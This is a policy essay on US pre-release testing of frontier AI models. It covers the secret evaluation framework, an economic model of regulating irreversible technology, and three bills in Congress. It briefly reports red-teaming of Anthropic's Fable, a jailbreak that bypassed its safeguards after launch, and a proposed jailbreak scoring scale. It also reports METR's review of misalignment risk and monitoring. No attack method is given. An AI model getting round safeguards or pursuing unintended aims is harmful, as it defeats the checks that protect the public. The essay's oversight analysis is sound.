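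The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order and the export controls together amount to licensing without a law. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of politics, had reached much the same view by late June. This is a fair description of how the two releases went, but it is harder to show that OpenAI complied because it feared being treated like Anthropic. OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with officials for about a month, starting before the June order against Anthropic.

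### The framework nobody can read

On 4 August White House staff went over the finished framework with industry. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and Forlini (2026) in *Fortune* both report that only participating companies would get the details. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), the reasons given for secrecy were national security and that the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, answered that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works.

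The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Joe Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government sent the group 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the government withheld everything else, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

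The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the list, which covers 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners could have a covered model early

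The last of those messages is dated 17 September, ten weeks after the government cleared GPT-5.6, so officials were still approving partners well after the June emergency. One legal ground for secrecy is a 2015 cybersecurity law, which Congress last extended only to 11 December, but the government has others.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in *Lawfare*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

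### Fast, but is it adaptive?

The June episode was fast, though a feedback loop needs more than speed. Within three weeks, the government received evidence, acted, saw a company change its product and reversed itself, while an ordinary federal rule takes about four years.

The order provides for measuring only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at biology could fall below the threshold. Officials may share their results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order sets no date for reviewing the framework and requires no report on its results to Congress or the public. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework fills these gaps.

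OpenAI's limited release was in effect a pilot to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Twenty trusted partners can show quite well whether the safeguards get in the way of legitimate work, but they can show little about misuse, because a trusted partner is by definition unlikely to attack anybody. China's ministries chose pilot sites that were likely to succeed, and this pilot had a similar bias, though for a much better reason.

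To gather other evidence about misuse, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard Nvidia chip, for automated attempts to break its safeguards, and it hired human testers. But Anthropic's experience suggests that testing before release leaves gaps. Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private groups had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and the government still learned of a bypass within three days of the launch. The bypass may have been trivial, but nobody had agreed beforehand how to tell a trivial bypass from a serious one.

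Anthropic has since proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. If officials had used the first criterion in June, they would have had to try the same prompts on other models before ordering a withdrawal. But the companies would be writing the scale that regulators use to judge them. Officials could limit that risk by scoring a sample of jailbreaks themselves and comparing the results, as New York State's auditors did with the city's reviews of hiring software.

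Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether the government will review their models. That seems right, since published test questions would help attackers as well as developers who wanted to train their models to pass. Without revealing the questions, the government could also publish how many models it had examined, how long each review took, how many releases it had delayed, and how often later evidence justified the delay.

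### A limit that moves only when the regulator learns

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, work out what a government should do when one mistake could be permanent and the developer knows more than it does. Their model runs like this:

1. A developer and a regulator start with the same estimate of the chance that a technology is safe.
2. The developer builds in steps that nobody can undo. As it goes, it privately learns about the danger and decides whether to continue.
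3. Given the same information, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because it would bear only part of the harm.
4. The regulator can't see what the developer has learned, and doesn't even know how much there is to learn. It can only tax the developer according to how far it goes. (The tax can be any burden, including legal barriers.)
5. The regulator picks the tax that gives the best result if the developer's learning unfolds in the worst possible way for the public.

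The proposed policy charges a fixed fee at the start, leaves further steps untaxed up to a hard limit, and imposes a prohibitive tax beyond it. The fee equals everything the developer would expect to gain if it never learned anything. Learning can only make the project more attractive to the developer, so the developer will always pay. Because steps within the limit are untaxed, the developer stops when its own findings turn bad enough, which is also when the regulator would want it to stop.

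The hard limit deals with the opposite case, in which the technology causes no harm until it causes a disaster. Each step without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, so the developer continues on evidence the regulator would consider too weak. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this is the worst kind of learning for the public, whose losses can grow without bound unless there is a hard limit or a tax that rises steeply enough to work like one.

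Some invented numbers, adapted from one of their examples, show how the limit works. If the technology is safe, each step is worth 1 to the developer and 1 to the public. If it is harmful, stopping after *L* steps costs the developer *L* and the public *L* + *L*². Both sides start out 90% sure that it is safe, so their expected gains are:

developer: 0.9*L* − 0.1*L* = 0.8*L*

public: 0.9*L* − 0.1(*L* + *L*²) = 0.8*L* − 0.1*L*²

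The regulator sets the limit at 8 steps, where the sum of the two is highest, and charges a fee of 6.4. With no limit, the developer would take all 100 possible steps, and the public's expected result would be −920.

A limit of 8 is right only because the fee compensates the public. A regulator that ignored the developer's profit would set the limit at 4. The US order mentions no fee, so a government that followed the model without charging a fee should choose a limit closer to 4 than to 8.

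The limit should change only when the regulator's own estimate changes. In the example, a developer wants to take all 100 steps whether it has become 95% or 99% sure of safety. The regulator would prefer to stop at 9 steps in the first case and 49 in the second, but it can't tell which case it is in from the developer's desire to continue.

### Tests that would miss the danger

A regulator therefore needs its own tests, and the limit can be no better than those tests. Suppose the regulator in the example runs one test, which safe models always pass, and expects to learn nothing afterwards. The table shows what it should conclude when a model passes.

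| Dangerous models the test would catch | Chance of safety after a pass | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 8 steps |
| 10% | 90.9% | 9 steps |
| 50% | 94.7% | 17 steps |
| 90% | 98.9% | 89 steps |

A regulator that thought its test caught 90% of dangerous models when it caught only 10% would allow 89 steps where it should allow 9. The public's expected loss would then be about 650, before counting the fee. The feedback loop would still have worked as designed, because the regulator ran a test, read the result and changed the rule.

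METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

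A finding that depends on models' limited ability goes out of date as models become more capable. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, models' time horizons would have nearly doubled between July and the October review. A company could repeat the same tests every quarter, get the same reassuring result, and not notice when it became wrong.

The review also shows that outsiders can learn from secret material. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The government could let a reviewer like METR read the classified test results and publish a verdict, but it would have to allow unwelcome verdicts.

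Whether a 30-day delay is worth its cost also depends on how good the test is. If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *d* the chance that the test catches the danger in time, and *H* the harm, the delay is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *H* exceeds its cost. Suppose a month's delay costs $1 billion and one model in a thousand is dangerous. If the test catches half of the dangerous models, the delay is worthwhile when the harm would exceed $2 trillion. If it catches only 5%, the harm would have to exceed $20 trillion, because the test would delay useful products just as long but miss most of the dangerous models.

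### Where AI may not fit the model

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume one developer. A limit on one American company does little if its rivals, some of them Chinese, keep going. A hard limit on AI would need most of the leading developers to accept it, and their model doesn't cover how to get that agreement.

The regulator must also be able to measure how far the developer has gone. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest measuring the computing power used in training, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came from the same underlying model and posed different risks because one had stronger safeguards. Developers also find ways to build more capable models with the same computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow increasingly dangerous models over time.

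The version with a moving limit assumes that the developer knows everything the regulator knows. In June, the government at first gave Anthropic only a verbal account of the Amazon jailbreak. That will probably happen again with classified tests. A developer can't respond to a danger it doesn't know about, so secrecy reduces the benefit of leaving the developer free to react to bad news.

The model further assumes that both sides start from the same estimate, but Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which the more worried and less worried forecasters of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100. It also requires the developer's beliefs to be right on average, however little the developer learns. If a company's tests miss the same danger every time, the company will be overconfident on average and may not stop when it should.

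Adaptive experimentation also applies earlier than the executive order. It limits development, whereas the order deals with the weeks before release, when training is largely over. Any harm an AI model caused during training or internal use would come before the government's 30 days began.

Some AI is easier to recall than the model assumes. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening because it ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so the case for testing before release is strongest for such models. The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

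### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to replace this improvised arrangement with a statute, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
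|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Evaluation | By a new federal regulator | By a new federal regulator | Government evaluators work inside the companies |
| Power to stop a release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Government can block a model and limit how fast capabilities grow |
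| Scope for revision | No binding federal safety standards to revise | Regulator could raise or lower its bar from one approval to the next | Regulator could adjust the limits on growth |

The MONITOR Act differs most in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under a power to block, a model is released unless officials find a problem in time, whereas required approval prevents release until they have reviewed it. The proposed SANDBOX Act does the opposite of required approval, favouring the company if an agency doesn't respond. Waiting is the safer default when a mistake can't be undone, but an understaffed regulator would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

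Required approval would give officials considerable power over individual companies. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that gives its own party's campaign early access to a new model and refuses the other side. It wants mandatory disclosure, a right to go to court and possibly a congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a transparent statutory process governs the decision. If the government did not publish its reasons, courts and rival companies could not tell whether it had restricted a model out of caution or to punish the company.

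The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy. Its limits on the growth of capabilities resemble their hard limit, and its resident evaluators could give the regulator its own knowledge for deciding whether to move that limit. To guard against capture, the regulator would do well to rotate the evaluators and have a second team repeat some of their tests. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Koh and Sanguanmoo calculate that penalties tied to the actual outcome would reduce the conflict between developer and regulator but not end it, because a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

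The FRONTIER Act would require the least of companies because it sets no binding federal standards, but it could still produce federal evaluations that legislators might later use to write standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so states could keep trying stricter rules. This is more useful for problems that stay within a state than for a model that someone in another state could use to attack a power grid.

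Any of these laws would need a deadline for the regulator to report whether its tests caught what they were meant to catch, so that the law could be revised. The regulator could find out by planting known dangerous abilities in a copy of a model and counting how often its evaluators noticed them. It would need to repeat this with each generation of models, and it could publish the detection rate without publishing the tests.

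Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Models' time horizons would grow between 6-fold and 32-fold in that period at the two doubling rates METR has measured. Evaluators hired under the act would need tests for models far more capable than the ones that prompted it.
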